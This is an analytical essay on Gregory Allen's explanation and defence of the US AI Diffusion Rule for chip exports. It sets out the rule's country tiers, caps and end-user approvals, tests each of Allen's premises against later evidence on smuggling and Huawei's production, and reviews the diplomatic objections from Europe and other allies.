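# Gregory Allen of CSIS on the AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

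## Who Gregory Allen is and what the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that would have limited how many advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips most of the world could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, released it on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left the presidency. Its formal title was "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", where "diffusion" means the spread of AI technology between countries. Exporters never had to comply with it because, under the next president, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

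Gregory C. Allen explained the AI Diffusion Rule to the public on the day it came out. At the time, he ran the Wadhwani AI Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In a podcast episode, CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), he went through most of the scheme with numbers and largely defended it.

Before joining CSIS, Allen was director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. CSIS (2022) announced his hiring that April and credited him with overseeing the development and implementation of the Defense Department's AI strategy. A year later CSIS (2023) opened the Wadhwani center with $5 million from the entrepreneur Romesh Wadhwani and Allen as founding director. In November 2025 CSIS (2025) gave the post to Aalok Mehta, who had worked on policy at OpenAI and Google. Allen stayed on as a senior adviser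 and host of *The AI Policy Podcast* until April 2026, when he announced his departure in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*. He now heads Decision Tree Research, an independent firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies. *Mr. Gregory Allen*, a speaker page from the chip-industry trade fair SEMICON Taiwan, quotes *The Economist* as placing his export-control work "very much at the center of the formulation of current U.S. policy". Speakers usually supply such pages, so Allen presumably chose the quotation.

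Allen (2025) began *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee that April, by telling members that CSIS "does not take policy positions" and that the views were his own. CSIS therefore has no position on the AI Diffusion Rule, and not all of the people who work or worked there agreed with Allen about it.

### Chip controls before 2025

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI development can control few of the things its rival needs. Model designs and supporting code are often public, but chips are physical goods, and training the largest models takes a great many of them. In the rule's official Federal Register text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that training such models takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. The agency added that many of the foreign developers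 who train them use chips made with American technology, which lets the United States regulate sales of those chips between two other countries.

Allen noted on his podcast that the first Trump administration had already used chip export controls against two Chinese companies, ZTE and Huawei. In October 2022, BIS began requiring a license to export advanced AI chips, and some of the machines that make them, to China. It had found that Chinese military and intelligence services would use AI for planning, weapons design and surveillance. A chip needed a license only if it exceeded thresholds for both total processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, blew fuses on finished A100 chips to slow their connections without reducing their processing power, and sold them in China as the A800. The H800 was a similar cut-down version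 of the newer H100. Allen testified that officials understood by December 2022 that this defeated the purpose of the controls, but they didn't close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China passed $9 billion over the twelve months the gap was open.

The October 2023 revision also extended BIS's license requirements to several countries beyond China, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, partly because officials worried that Chinese customers could use chips in other countries over the internet. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) traces the AI Diffusion Rule to the bargaining that followed. After months of talks, the Emirati company G42 divested from Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. Most of those involved found the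 process frustrating, and US officials wanted a standard procedure to replace much of the country-by-country negotiation. Allen described the result as the G42 bargain applied to the entire world.

### Three tiers and a cap

The AI Diffusion Rule addressed large numbers of chips going to any country, whereas earlier controls had covered even small numbers going to a limited set of countries. BIS required a license to export advanced AI chips to every destination, including allies, with exceptions.

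BIS measured computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The license requirement began at 4,800 TPP, or lower for some especially dense chips. Almost nobody discussed the rule in TPP. The familiar chip counts come from the White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and work out to about 15,800 TPP per chip, the TPP of one H100. Allen used H100 equivalents throughout.

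Tier one consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Allen said they faced "basically no restrictions", which is nearly accurate. A buyer there still had to certify, among other things, that it would not rent out the chips to outsiders for training the most powerful models, and above roughly 16,000 H100 equivalents the exporter had to file that certificate with BIS. The license exception also depended on the buyer's home country, so a data center in France that belonged to a company from outside tier one would have needed a license.

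Tier three consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of these countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its presumption of denial for exports to all of these places and to their companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Allen sums this up as "You're not buying any chips", which is accurate enough for data-center chips but leaves out an older exception for some chips not meant for data centers.

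Every other country was in tier two, including close US partners such as Israel and Singapore, whose record on smuggling counted against them. BIS set a cap of 790 million TPP for each country, or about 50,000 H100 equivalents. It would presume approval for license applications up to that total and refuse them afterwards. The cap was a single allowance for the three years from 2025 to 2027, though Allen didn't mention a period and a listener could easily have taken it for an annual quota. It limited the stock of chips, so BIS would stop counting those that failed or left the country. Chips that had arrived before 2025 would not count either. The official text is inconsistent about the period. In the introduction, BIS adds up licenses "in a given calendar year", but in the operative provision, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, it adds them up cumulatively from 2025.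 The operative wording has legal force, and it fits the rest of the scheme.

A tier-two government could have its cap raised by up to 100 percent, to about 100,000 H100 equivalents, by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips. Allen said the government would have to agree in return to decouple from China in AI, but the published terms were milder. BIS asked for a commitment to protect chips in line with US national security interests, and the White House spoke of aligning export controls, clean energy and technology security. Allen may well have been right that American negotiators would demand decoupling, since they had obtained it from G42, but the regulation did not require it of governments.

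Small purchases did not count toward the cap. Any buyer not based in tier three could receive up to 26.9 million TPP, about 1,700 H100 equivalents, per calendar year without a license. The exporter had to collect a certificate and report to BIS. Allen called this an "express lane" for orders of fewer than 1,700 chips. But the limit applied to a buyer's yearly total from all suppliers, so a company could not avoid it by splitting a big order into small ones. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to fit under the limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations.

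### Verified end users

For a project the size of a modern AI data center, the caps mattered less than a second system, which approved companies instead of countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called an approved company a "validated end user"; Allen says "verified" to mean the same thing. Chips going to these companies did not count against the host country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

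To qualify, a company had to run its data centers to the security standard that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. The conditions included windowless server areas and either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The company also had to end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from tier-three firms, which was a form of decoupling from China that the rule imposed on companies.

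Universal status was for companies with headquarters in tier one, such as Microsoft or Google. One approval let them build in any country outside tier three, within limits on where their computing power could sit:

- no more than 25 percent of it outside tier one
- no more than 7 percent of it in any single country outside tier one
- for American companies only, no more than 50 percent of it outside the United States

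Allen told listeners that a company seeking universal status must keep half its computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one tier-two country. He left out the 25 percent limit, which a company with projects in many countries would reach well before the 7 percent limit. He also wrongly presented the 50 percent limit as applying to every company. Mistral, the French developer he named as a possible partner for tier-two countries, could have held universal status without any chips in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment commentary includes the 25 percent limit but makes the same mistake about the 50 percent limit.

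Companies from tier two could also get national status, one country at a time. BIS gave each of these companies its own chip allowance, which grew every quarter. The agency aimed to keep each company's chips about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. It is unclear whether a company could qualify without an agreement between the two governments, because one provision in AGORA's copy of the rule requires an agreement, while another merely allows Washington to seek assurances first.

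| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalents, about | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small purchases | 26.9 million | 1,700 | One buyer, each calendar year |
| Tier-two country cap | 790 million | 50,000 | Whole country, 2025 to 2027 |
| Cap with an agreement | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 | Whole country, 2025 to 2027 |
| National verified end user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | One company in one country |
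| The same, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | One company in one country |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | One company in one country |

By the end of 2025, one approved company could have held as many chips as BIS would have allowed all the unapproved buyers in a country combined, even with an agreement in place.

### What Kenya could have bought

Allen used Kenya to show how the rule's parts worked together. He said Kenya could buy 50,000 chips on its own, or 100,000 with an agreement. If Microsoft, Google or Amazon's cloud business obtained universal status, that company could build data centers there with still more chips. For comparison, he said the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI had recently built in Tennessee, a world-leading facility at the time, had 100,000 H100s.

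His first two figures match the Federal Register once you add the dates. Kenyan buyers without verified status could together have bought up to 50,000 or 100,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, and a Kenyan university could have bought up to 1,700 a year in addition to that total.

Allen put no number on the third route because it depends on the size of the cloud company. Suppose an American company with universal status owned the equivalent of one million H100s worldwide. It could place 70,000 of them in Kenya, which would bring the country's total to 120,000 without an agreement and 170,000 with one. A second company of the same size could add another 70,000. The 25 percent limit would allow each company 250,000 across all countries outside tier one, enough to fill the 7 percent allowance in three countries and part of a fourth. The White House said that the 7 percent was "likely"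 to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. To place even 200,000 in a single country, a company would need nearly three million worldwide.

A Kenyan company with national status could have acquired up to 320,000 chips by 2027, more than any of these. The number of chips a country like Kenya could get would have depended mostly on whether the owners of its data centers accepted American security conditions. The 50,000 figure that drew attention was the allowance for buyers who did not accept them.

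### Model weights and timing

The rule's other half, which Allen did not cover in his first-day summary, concerned model weights, the trained parameters that determine what an AI model does. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the whole model without needing the chips that trained it. BIS therefore required a license to export the weights of any closed model (one whose weights are unpublished) trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and it presumed denial for recipients based outside tier one. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no existing model had crossed that threshold. The rule did not control published weights, and the threshold would rise as the best published models improved. Customers abroad could still use even the most powerful American models over the internet.

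BIS issued all this as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect without a prior round of public comment and stands unless the agency changes it. The rule was effective on the day of release, and companies could use some of the new exceptions immediately. The restrictions would bind exporters from 15 May 2025, which was also the deadline for comments, and some of the security standards for data centers would follow in January 2026. Allen summarized this as a rule that would take effect "in a matter of months". He said Biden's officials knew that they were leaving the work to Donald Trump's. "If they do nothing, it happens", he said of the incoming administration, which had until the middle of May to decide.

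## Allen's case for the rule, premise by premise

Allen made his case in conversation with a CSIS colleague, Andrew Schwartz, and never set it out as a formal argument. His case rests on five premises. He thought the United States needed a drastic rule because powerful AI was close and smugglers were getting chips into China. He thought the country could risk one because Nvidia had more customers than chips and buyers abroad had no other supplier. He also thought the rule would fail unless Washington approved new energy projects faster.

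### 1. Transformative AI is a few years away, so extreme measures are justified

Allen began with results from ARC-AGI, a test the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to measure whether a system can solve problems unlike those in its training data. Allen told CSIS listeners that the best models scored zero that year and about 5 percent as late as November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 85 percent. Chollet, long a skeptic, called the result "new territory".

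Allen also relied on forecasts from the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected human-level AI during Trump's term. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just written, with a former Trump security official, that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most sciences by 2027. Allen said Biden's officials believed they had only a few years left. He called the rule their "break glass in case of emergency" tool and admitted that the measures were "pretty extreme".

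One benchmark and two executives' forecasts are weak evidence for licensing chip sales to the entire world, especially when the executives were raising money on the same forecasts. But AI has since moved in the direction Allen expected. In his June 2026 Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, former Trump National Security Council official David Feith called Anthropic's Mythos model a warning of how powerful AI hacking could become. By December the debate had moved on to models that build their own successors without human help. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, describes this as "not yet possible" but perhaps near. Amodei's forecast still has a year left to come true, and Altman's has two.

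Even if AI will soon be transformative, it is harder to show that the United States can stay ahead. A week after Allen spoke, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to one OpenAI had unveiled only four months earlier. By March 2025, Allen wrote that a lead of more than a year or two was unrealistic, even with extremely aggressive controls.

### 2. Smuggling to China is large enough to need a worldwide rule

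On the podcast Allen called Singapore a massive source of smuggling to China, but he gave no figures. He gave them in his March CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. While Nvidia could still sell the A800 and H800 to China, Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle better chips. Industry sources told Allen that large operations to smuggle H100s were running by early 2024. In mid-2024, reporters from *The Information*, a technology news site, interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines before an inspection.

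Allen also pointed out that Nvidia billed 18 percent of its revenue to Singapore but shipped only 2 percent there. This is weaker evidence because a company can pay from Singapore for chips that legally go to another country.

Eight networks with $100 million each make at least $800 million. In later testimony Allen put the price of a leading AI chip at $25,000 to $60,000, which would make that roughly 13,000 to 32,000 chips. Researchers have since produced much larger estimates:

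- CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from a Washington think tank, gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone.
- Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research institute that tracks AI computing, gives 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents through 2025. The median is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for smuggling that nobody detected.
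- Trade data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* contain a suspicious gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Allen was right about the scale and, if anything, understated it. Epoch AI's median estimate equals the combined allowances of 13 tier-two countries, at 50,000 chips each.

This does not settle whether a worldwide rule was needed. At the prices Allen gives, a $100 million deal involves about 1,700 to 4,000 chips. A network could have split such a deal among up to three front companies and stayed within the yearly license-free limit of 1,700 chips per buyer, provided nobody noticed that the companies were fronts. The caps would have hindered much bigger operations. But BIS could instead have required licenses only for the countries that smugglers used most, and it moved toward that approach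 in November 2026 with new requirements for five high-risk countries.

Allen himself worried about enforcement. BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police all American exports with both civilian and military uses. In the March report, he wrote that the worst choice was to regulate aggressively "but with large loopholes and weak enforcement". The AI Diffusion Rule would also have required the agency to check quotas, certificates and company reports from most of the world.

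### 3. Nvidia sells every chip it can have made, so the rule moves sales and does not reduce them

Nvidia designs its chips and pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Allen said TSMC could not make enough chips to meet demand, and that Nvidia had more than one willing buyer for every chip it received. If the rule stopped Nvidia from selling a chip in a tier-two country, someone in Texas or Canada would buy it. He noted that Nvidia had not warned its investors of even "$1 of decreased revenue". In March he added a story from Larry Ellison, the cofounder of Oracle, about a dinner at which Ellison and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to take their money.

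Nvidia still attacked the rule in a public statement, calling it "misguided" and a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret", and predicting that it would weaken American competitiveness. Allen's point about supply does not answer this complaint, because a company can sell every chip it has this year and still permanently lose a country's business if that country builds its data centers on a competitor's hardware. Allen needed his fourth premise to rule that out.

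Other critics exaggerated. The Lexington Institute's *Commerce AI Diffusion Export Rule* quotes Ken Glueck of Oracle, who said the rule would shrink the world chip market for American companies by 80 percent and "hand it to the Chinese". That is hard to believe, because the rule left tier one almost free of limits. According to *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), an earlier Rhodium Group analysis of the rule, American cloud companies already owned most of the world's AI computing power.

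Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reacted quite differently, saying the company was "confident" it could meet the security standards and still serve customers around the world. Allen described this as "closer to neutral, maybe soft support". Smith was a CSIS trustee, as Schwartz mentioned on air, and Microsoft had a commercial reason not to object, because foreign buyers who wanted more chips than their country's cap allowed would have had to turn to approved companies like Microsoft.

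Allen thought that much of the industry's anger was about the process, because officials had given companies ten days to comment on a rule they needed months to digest. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) complains of a policy "rushed out the door days before a presidential transition", but it also warns that the rule would give up strategic markets to competitors. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, had objected to the substance before the rule came out, attacking the planned caps in a letter described in the Lexington Institute's *Cantwell, Cruz*.

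Nobody ever enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so the best test of this premise is Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market. The company earned $17 billion from Chinese customers in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The next year Huang said that its share there had "dropped to zero", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, up from 4.5 million in 2025. Other buyers took China's place, as we would expect if Allen is right. He made the same argument about chipmaking machines in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, telling senators in December 2025 that controls had changed who bought the machines without destroying demand for them.

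### 4. Countries refused American chips could not buy Chinese ones

"The alternative to taking this deal with America is no AI chips", Allen said. China's best AI chips are Huawei's Ascend series. Allen had learned that TSMC had made most of them, after Huawei ordered them through shell companies, and that TSMC had now stopped. That left Huawei with SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. At 7 nanometers, the most advanced manufacturing generation it had mastered, SMIC could process only 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month. Huawei also needed that production line for phones and laptops. Allen called the idea that Huawei would soon be exporting AI chips around the world "just not credible".

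Senator Cruz claimed the opposite, writing on the day of the rule's release that it would "crush American semiconductor leadership". At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said it "would've handed over key markets to China", as TechTarget reported. Republican senators had asked the Commerce Department in April to withdraw the rule, partly to keep China from taking the lead in AI (Office of Sen. Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

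In January 2025 Allen said on the podcast that a shortage of etching and deposition machines was holding SMIC back. In April he told the House Science Committee's research subcommittee that SMIC expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. His sources now said that SMIC had solved the shortage by taking over American machines from other Chinese factories. Two of the sellers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought the machines legally by promising to make only older kinds of chips. SMIC negotiated the deal in late 2024 and completed it in early 2025, so the shortage was already ending when Allen described it.

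Allen's March report contains enough detail to estimate how many AI chips a wafer yields. A wafer holds about 80 of Huawei's processor dies (single pieces of silicon), of which about 20 percent work. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, needs two dies, and about 75 percent of the assembled chips survive packaging.

| If SMIC made only AI chips | 20,000 wafers a month | 50,000 wafers a month |
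|---|---|---|
| Dies cut per month | 1.6 million | 4 million |
| Working dies per month | 320,000 | 800,000 |
| Finished 910Cs per month | 120,000 | 300,000 |
| Finished 910Cs per year | 1.4 million | 3.6 million |

Even the January figure allows for more than a million chips a year, so the wafer count alone never supported "no AI chips." Allen's argument also depended on SMIC using much of its capacity for phones and on Chinese AI companies buying whatever Huawei made. The higher figure badly weakens his claim that Huawei couldn't produce in volume, but it doesn't show that Huawei would have chips to spare for foreign buyers.

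Huawei did increase production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip consulting firm SemiAnalysis, puts Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs in 2025. Bloomberg's sources, in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025), said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis' figure. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types for 2026.

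These chips are weak, however. Epoch AI calculates that the 1.5 million are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also arrives at 4 percent for 2026, using assumptions deliberately generous to Huawei. Even if China exported all of Huawei's 2026 production, it would fill the 50,000-chip caps of fewer than 18 countries.

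The main bottleneck is now high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Huawei had stockpiled Korean memory as well as TSMC dies, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Evidence of exports is limited. TrendForce (2025) reported that in May 2025 a Malaysian company, Skyvast, launched a service on Huawei servers and planned to install 3,000 high-performance chips with a Chinese partner by 2026. Even if all 3,000 were Huawei's, they would amount to less than 6 percent of what Malaysia could have bought from Nvidia under its cap.

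Allen was therefore wrong to say "no AI chips", but nearly right about exports. Cruz's prediction required a Chinese supplier with chips to sell, and none existed. China did have AI models to offer, however. Goujon and colleagues doubted that American controls could confine Chinese AI to its home market, since DeepSeek had published R1 for anyone to download. A country could buy Nvidia chips under the rule and run Chinese models on them.

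### 5. The rule works only with faster energy permitting

Allen's support for the rule depended on immediate reform of energy permitting, a condition that people who quote him as a defender of the rule tend to leave out. AI data centers use enormous amounts of electricity, and AI companies were complaining that they could not get enough of it in the United States. Without the reform, he said, "this policy will be a disaster". He called the rule and the reform a "one two punch" and pointed out that a Biden national security memorandum had already called for the reform.

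The danger came from the requirement that American companies with universal status keep at least half their computing power at home. A company with 400,000 chips in the United States could hold at most 400,000 abroad. If it couldn't get power for another American data center, for example because Virginia was short of power lines, it would also have to stop growing overseas, however much electricity was available there.

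Goujon and colleagues listed exponential growth in energy demand among the assumptions in American AI policy that might fail. DeepSeek had just shown that developers could train and run good models with much less computing power. Allen expected greater efficiency to increase demand, as it had with ordinary computer chips, because people find more uses for something as it gets cheaper. Spending since then supports his view. In December 2025 he told senators that five American companies would probably spend more than $450 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Local opposition to data centers has also grown, and Rhodium Group mentions a backlash around the November 2026 elections. If the AI Diffusion Rule had been in force, that opposition would have limited what American companies could build abroad.

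### Delay or a lasting lead

Someone could accept all five premises and still doubt that the rule's benefits outweighed its harms. Charles Wessner, also writing at CSIS, takes this position on chip controls in general. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He wants targeted restrictions together with sustained investment in American innovation. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, an earlier CSIS paper he co-wrote, accepts that keeping the most advanced chip technology from China makes sense but argues that restrictions alone are not enough.

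Allen agrees with some of this. In his March report he wrote that export controls "can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them". The two men differ over how much a delay is worth, which depends on the first premise. If AI that improves itself gives the leader a decisive advantage, a delay of a year or two could decide the contest. But if its effects arrive gradually, China will have time to catch up, and the United States will have given up sales and goodwill for a temporary lead. Rhodium Group calls this the fundamental question in the debate over controls, and nobody has the evidence to answer it yet.

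Some critics go further and say that controls made China stronger. Angela Zhang, a law professor, argued that by limiting China's access to chips the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation", with DeepSeek's efficient models as the proof. Allen conceded that the controls had influenced which kinds of efficiency DeepSeek worked on. He gave three reasons to reject the rest:

1. Every leading AI company was already trying to get more out of its chips, because efficiency saves money. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, was obsessed with it before the controls existed.
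2. Critics ignored how far China might have got with unlimited chips. Allen thought it entirely possible that China would have been ahead.
3. Nvidia's supply was limited, so every chip it sold to China would have come out of another customer's allocation, usually an American one.

The first reason is the strongest because DeepSeek's gains matched a trend that researchers had measured for years. Nobody can test the second. The third repeats Allen's premise about Nvidia, which holds only while chips are scarce.

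In December 2025 Allen made a further small concession to the critics, accepting that American controls had made Chinese leaders and companies want self-sufficiency more. But the memory-chip maker YMTC had already assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, before any significant controls applied to it. Wanting self-sufficiency is also different from achieving it, and China had come to dominate solar cells without any American controls to prompt it.

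DeepSeek is also a poor test of strict controls. The company says it trained V3, the base model for R1, on H800s, which Nvidia had sold to China legally. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

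## What the tiers would cost in diplomacy

The United States has treaties to defend many more than 18 countries, so some of its allies were bound to be left out of tier one. Allen told CSIS listeners that, as government officials had explained it to him, close allies qualified only if they also had a history of trusted cooperation on sensitive technology, had a record of stopping smugglers, and sided with the United States in the technology competition with China.

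The rule left Israel, Singapore and Turkey out of the top tier because of smuggling. Allen called Turkey, a NATO member, a massive source of smuggling to Russia.

Smuggling less obviously explains why Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states, all NATO members, also missed tier one. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Barath Harithas (2025), then a senior fellow in the think tank's economics program, inferred that Washington had an unofficial test of whether a partner's export controls and enforcement mirrored US ones, so even a loyal ally could fail if its agencies were too weak.

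### Europe objects

The AI Diffusion Rule divided the European Union, placing ten members in tier one and 17 outside it. On the day of its release, the European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* objected that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, complained of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and said the rule could hold back the three countries' AI industries. Members of the European Parliament (2025) made much the same complaint in a question to the Commission.

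Poland's objection is the most informative because it included a number. Dariusz Standerski, the deputy minister for digital affairs, said Poland would use less than 10 percent of its limit in 2025, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland’s long-term tech planning* (2025). That is fewer than 5,000 H100 equivalents. He did not expect the limit to halt Polish AI development that year or the next. He objected that American decisions looked arbitrary, which made long-term planning difficult.

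PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025) reported that the Polish embassy had asked Washington for an explanation. In March, according to Reuters, Standerski said the Biden administration "was unable to provide us with a specific reason" for putting Poland in tier two. If officials had criteria they could describe to Allen, they apparently did not tell Poland, an ally, which ones it had failed. Poland lobbied to move to tier one. Its deputy prime minister raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance in Paris, and Standerski saw "a big chance" of success.

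### The carrot and the G42 model

Allen called the rule's offer to tier-two countries a "diplomatic carrot" and predicted that many of them would be pleased. Governments had complained to Washington about waiting for licenses to buy as few as 12 chips, and the express lane would end those waits. Approved companies, American or local, could build large data centers in these countries, and the countries would know the terms in advance. In return, they would give up Chinese AI technology.

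Whether a country saw the rule as an incentive depended on what access it had before. Harithas pointed out that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a license for any advanced chip, so the rule made it easier for them to buy. Other tier-two countries, including Poland, had faced no restrictions, and the rule capped the access they already had.

Allen's model was the Emirati company G42. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* (Allen, Adamson and colleagues, 2025), written after a research trip in October 2024, describes G42's deal with Microsoft. The Emirati government paid travel costs for some of the delegation but had no say in the text.

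In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the Emirates' national security adviser. G42 and its data center subsidiary, Khazna, were building three sites for Microsoft in the Emirates, with room for about 80,000 to 90,000 H100s. The deal reportedly barred G42 from using Microsoft's chips or services for surveillance, and G42 needed Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. A G42 representative said the company had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware, though much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched Huawei equipment being removed.

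Allen and colleagues were much warier about this than Allen was on the podcast. G42's stakes in Chinese companies had reportedly gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. To them, this looked more like reorganization than true divestment. The state telecoms company e&, which owned 40 percent of Khazna as of 2021, was still working with Huawei. Emirati officials accepted decoupling in AI, but one top strategist called a complete break with China "anathema". Officials also said repeatedly that they would leave Chinese AI because American technology was better, so the bargain might not last if the United States lost its lead.

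The Emiratis did want some of what Allen said the rule would provide. Officials complained that American requirements kept changing and that nobody would tell them how to earn a better classification. A G42 executive said compliance costs were driving customers to less careful competitors and wanted Washington to hold companies everywhere to the same standard. The rule went a long way toward a common standard but did not give countries a clear route to tier one, which Harithas urged Washington to add.

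The caps also left little room for projects as large as G42's. G42 and Microsoft planned a data center in Kenya that would start at 100 megawatts and grow to one gigawatt. If the data center held as many chips per megawatt as the Emirati sites, the first stage would use up Kenya's 50,000-chip cap. The finished project would need at least 500,000 H100s, while G42 could have held 320,000 there in 2027 as an approved company.

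### Harithas's warning

Harithas called the rule a "technocratic tour de force" and agreed with Allen that Huawei could not replace Nvidia abroad in the short term. He worried about what tier-two governments would do over the following years.

Harithas expected the tier-two countries' first reaction to be resentment, because the rule would keep even their approved companies about a generation behind the leaders. He thought "you are not allowed to try" was a very different message from "you were never going to win anyway", though the rule's defenders could reply that few of these countries had ever been serious contenders in AI. The caps would also look smaller every year as the leaders kept buying more computing power. An allowance of 50,000 H100s had the same computing power as about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,000 GB300s.

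Harithas expected resentful governments to comply in public, because they would still need the chips. They would use up their allowances and save chips for national projects. The richer ones would also start investing in hardware that Washington couldn't withhold, such as specialized chips for industrial tasks or processors based on RISC-V, an open chip architecture. He admitted that most RISC-V work on AI was at an early stage.

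Some of these countries might then pool their resources. Harithas described a possible "Third Way" bloc that would build AI systems good enough for most purposes without depending fully on either the United States or China.

Harithas ended with open models. The rule didn't restrict published weights, so tier-two developers had a reason to publish theirs. But he pointed out that they would have to rent chips for such a large training run, and a cloud company couldn't know in advance whether they would keep a promise to publish. He thought they were more likely to turn to smaller, efficient open models and build on Chinese ones like DeepSeek's. China could then lead in such models, even though the rule was meant to secure American leadership.

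The early steps in Harithas's argument are easier to believe than the later ones. Poland and the Baltic states were plainly offended. But he named no government that was working toward a bloc, and India, Switzerland and Yemen, all in tier two, have little in common besides their cap. His point about open models is stronger, but DeepSeek released R1 months before the caps would have limited anyone, so countries had a reason to use Chinese models with or without the rule.

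He also doubted that dependence on American cloud companies would last, because it would hold only while complying was less burdensome than switching and the alternatives stayed poor. Allen and colleagues had similar doubts. Microsoft executives told them the Emirates would find it very hard to switch back to Huawei, but G42 was already buying from several chip suppliers and designing its software to run on any of their chips.

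Harithas took most of his figures for the data centers at risk from SemiAnalysis:

| Country | Capacity planned or proposed | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027 | Up from 0.1 gigawatts in 2023 |
| India | about 3 gigawatts | Reliance Industries had announced a 3-gigawatt campus |
| Brazil | 4.75 gigawatts | One proposed "AI City" costing more than $90 billion |
| Indonesia | up to 0.5 gigawatts | One campus, with its first phase complete |
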